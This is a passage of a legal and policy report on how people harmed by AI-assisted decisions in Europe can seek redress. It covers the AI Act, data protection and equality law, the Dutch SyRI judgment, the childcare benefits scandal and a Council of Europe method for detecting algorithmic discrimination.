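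If she does suspect something, data protection law lets her request a copy of her personal data, which should include the translation. The office normally has a month to reply. But under EU asylum rules that took effect in June 2026, a country may allow as little as five days to appeal in some fast-track cases, so the copy could arrive after the deadline.

EU law requires a fuller explanation when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of which personal data the credit agency had used and how, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or data protection authority,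 which would decide how much the customer could see.

That ruling helps people whom a computer has turned down, but it does less for the asylum applicant, because an official decided her case. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person made the decision. The rules on high-risk systems now start in December 2027, so this right will probably be of little use before then.

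The translation error is fairly easy to prove, because an interpreter can compare the recording of her interview with the translation without understanding the software. It is much harder to prove that the software works worse for Tigrinya speakers in general, because she would need results from other people's files.

EU equality law eases the burden of proof in the areas it covers, such as employment. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if staff could not understand a pay system and women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to justify the system. But in *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer. A claimant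 may therefore need statistics that only the other side has.

Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that promote equal treatment, lists the use of statistical evidence in court and the unclear thresholds for unlawful bias as open challenges. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) warns that it is often unclear how far computer scientists' ideas of bias overlap with legal discrimination. Because of this uncertainty, a bad score on a fairness test does not settle a case, though it is useful evidence.

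In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make causation easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. New EU product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not discrimination.

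Even with good evidence, the applicant may find that no single body can give her a full remedy. An asylum court can overturn the refusal but cannot make the vendor repair its software. For the repair, she would need to go to a market surveillance authority, which cannot reopen her case. The time limit for her appeal keeps running while she works out which body to approach. She also needs a new decision before she is deported, because compensation afterwards would be a poor substitute.

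### The available routes

| Route | What a person may obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty, Articles 14 and 15 | Information, a complaint procedure and an effective remedy, through national law | Not yet in force |
| AI Act, Article 85 | An authority that takes her complaint into account | No right to compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role | Only certain high-risk uses |
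| Data protection law | Access to data, human review, compensation | Strongest rights apply only to fully automated decisions |
| Equality law | A court order or compensation | Needs a comparison with other people |
| National human rights institution | An inquiry or opinion, sometimes help in court | Often cannot issue binding orders |
| European Court of Human Rights | A binding judgment against a state | Only after the national courts, and often years later |
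| UN Human Rights Committee | A finding that a state violated her rights | Not binding like a judgment |

Under Article 14 of the treaty, parties will have to ensure that organisations document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that people get enough information to contest a decision. But the article requires remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already do. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and, where appropriate, notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system.

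The UN Human Rights Committee considers individual complaints only against states that have accepted the procedure, and the United States, China and Britain have not. UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, can raise a case with any government, but they cannot order a remedy.

National human rights institutions may be more useful than their lack of binding powers suggests. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's system for showing job adverts on Facebook discriminated by sex. Campaigners had tested the system by placing adverts and checking who saw them. A woman who never saw an advert could hardly have brought the case alone, because she would not have known that she had missed it.

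### Fundamental rights bodies under Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to help public bodies get evidence that individuals cannot. Each EU country lists its authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. The listed authorities can obtain the documents the Act requires for high-risk systems, including technical files and impact assessments. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

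In 2026 the EU changed how national bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents kept under the AI Act. They now request these through the market surveillance authority, although a recital preserves any direct powers they have under other laws. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, warns that this could delay access and weaken independent oversight, especially of police and migration authorities.

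The change could help an equality body that does not know which documents exist, since the authority should know what to ask for. But if the authority is slow or understaffed, the equality body has to wait. The power also covers only high-risk systems, so it does not extend to most of the evidence when a vendor uses the filter.

### The SyRI judgment

On 5 February 2020 a Dutch court stopped a fraud-detection system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) because it violated the right to private life. SyRI let public bodies combine their files on residents to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The software gave points for each warning sign, such as two benefit claimants registered at different addresses who apparently lived together. Analysts reviewed any case whose score passed a fixed cut-off and could recommend an investigation, but the government did not tell the people concerned.

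Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court in a brief that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular, according to the American Society of International Law.

The English text of the judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), follows the limitation test closely. The judges left open whether the legislation was clear enough to provide a legal basis. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and that the scale of fraud created a pressing need to act. But the law failed on proportionality, for several connected reasons:

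- The government kept the warning signs and the risk model secret, so nobody could check them or defend themselves properly.
- The law allowed so many kinds of data that the judges found it "hard to imagine" any that it excluded.
- No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

The state pointed out that analysts checked the results for errors. The judges did not think this was enough, because the final selection was secret too. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the judges said was not necessarily unlawful. But because the system could combine so much data and relied on risk profiles, they saw a risk that it would be biased against poorer people or immigrants. They did not find that discrimination had occurred.

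Because the groups challenged the legislation itself, they won without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and the secrecy that would have blocked an individual claim became their best argument. But the court declared the two individuals' claims inadmissible and refused to order the state to disclose its risk models or destroy the data. It awarded costs of €3,250.51 but no compensation. It also accepted that risk profiles can be lawful, so the government remained free to design a more transparent system.

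### The childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay what they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

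NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the Dutch child benefit scandal to an algorithm for finding fraud. In 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, partly because its risk system had used applicants' nationality.

But the algorithm was only part of the cause. Officials treated paperwork errors as fraud, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found even judges had played a role. Parents could appeal throughout, but doing so often did not help them.

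The government began compensating parents in 2020. These figures for the end of 2025 come from the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, and from a minister's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026):

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
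| Minimum compensation | €30,000 |
| Average compensation | About €40,400 |
| Basic compensation paid | Over €1.7 billion |
| Total cost of the recovery operation | About €6.9 billion |

The total also includes debt relief and other support. About 14,800 of the recognised parents failed a quick first check and were accepted only after a full review, so a scheme that used only the quick check would have missed a third of the victims.

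Parents with larger losses can claim more. They can accept a flat-rate offer, for which they mostly don't have to show that the wrongful demands caused their later problems, or ask for an individual calculation, for which they have to make that link plausible. The Dutch Ministry of Finance expects many parents to get less from the individual calculation, and those who choose it cannot return to the flat-rate offer. The ministry introduced the faster routes because about 9,000 people were waiting for a committee that could handle about 900 cases a year.

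Generous rules of proof risk compensating people who were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without really being victims. If that is right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. The dispute is partly about whether the tax office had sent parents a letter before it stopped their benefits. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, rejected the report in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that postal records can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent replied. Her objection to the figure of 20,000 is fair, but it does not prove that the payments were correct.

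Even a government that admits fault can fail to provide redress on time. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them, or 79%. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that penalty payments were no longer effective in getting the agency to decide on time. Palmen accepted that the system had been unable to help so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law.

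### A tool for detecting algorithmic discrimination

In September 2026 the experts Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou published a method for investigating cases like these. The method came out of a two-year project that the EU co-funded and the Council of Europe ran with equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal, according to the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026).

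Under the method, a caseworker first works out whether a case involves an AI system, then gathers information about the system, assesses it legally and technically, and considers what redress to seek. If a benefits claimant complains about repeated fraud checks, for example, the caseworker might start by asking the agency how it chose whom to check. Practitioners from equality bodies and human rights institutions discussed a draft of the method at a seminar in Brussels in April.

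The tool should be most useful to small equality bodies without technical staff. However, it gives them no new power to demand documents, so a caseworker may follow every step and still not get the data she needs. It is also too new for anyone to know whether it will help people win cases.

### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough can point to some good results. The SyRI claimants won under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, and American civil rights law made Workday answer claims about its hiring software. The asylum applicant needs no AI law to show a judge that her translation is wrong. Older laws also apply regardless of the technology, so a vendor cannot escape them by arguing that its product is not AI.

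Secrecy is a serious obstacle for someone acting alone, but organisations can sometimes get around it by challenging the legislation, as in SyRI, or by testing a system from outside, as in the Meta case. The childcare scandal only partly supports the argument that secrecy and foreign suppliers make these rights useless in practice. The parents struggled to find out why the tax office suspected them, but they also lost because the courts accepted a harsh rule that anyone could read.

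The AI Act and EU data protection law also apply to many companies based outside the EU, but an authority in The Hague cannot easily inspect an office in California. People outside the EU have even less protection. EDRi and its partners point out that European companies may export AI systems that the Act bans at home. Someone abroad who is harmed by such a system would probably have to rely on her own country's courts, which may have no access to the developer's records.

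Existing law therefore seems adequate for many individual mistakes, provided the person finds out in time. It works much less well for hidden patterns and cross-border harm. A modest change in procedure might help the asylum applicant more than another general right. The office could tell her that software translated her statement and give her the translation with the refusal. Her time to appeal could start only once she has both.
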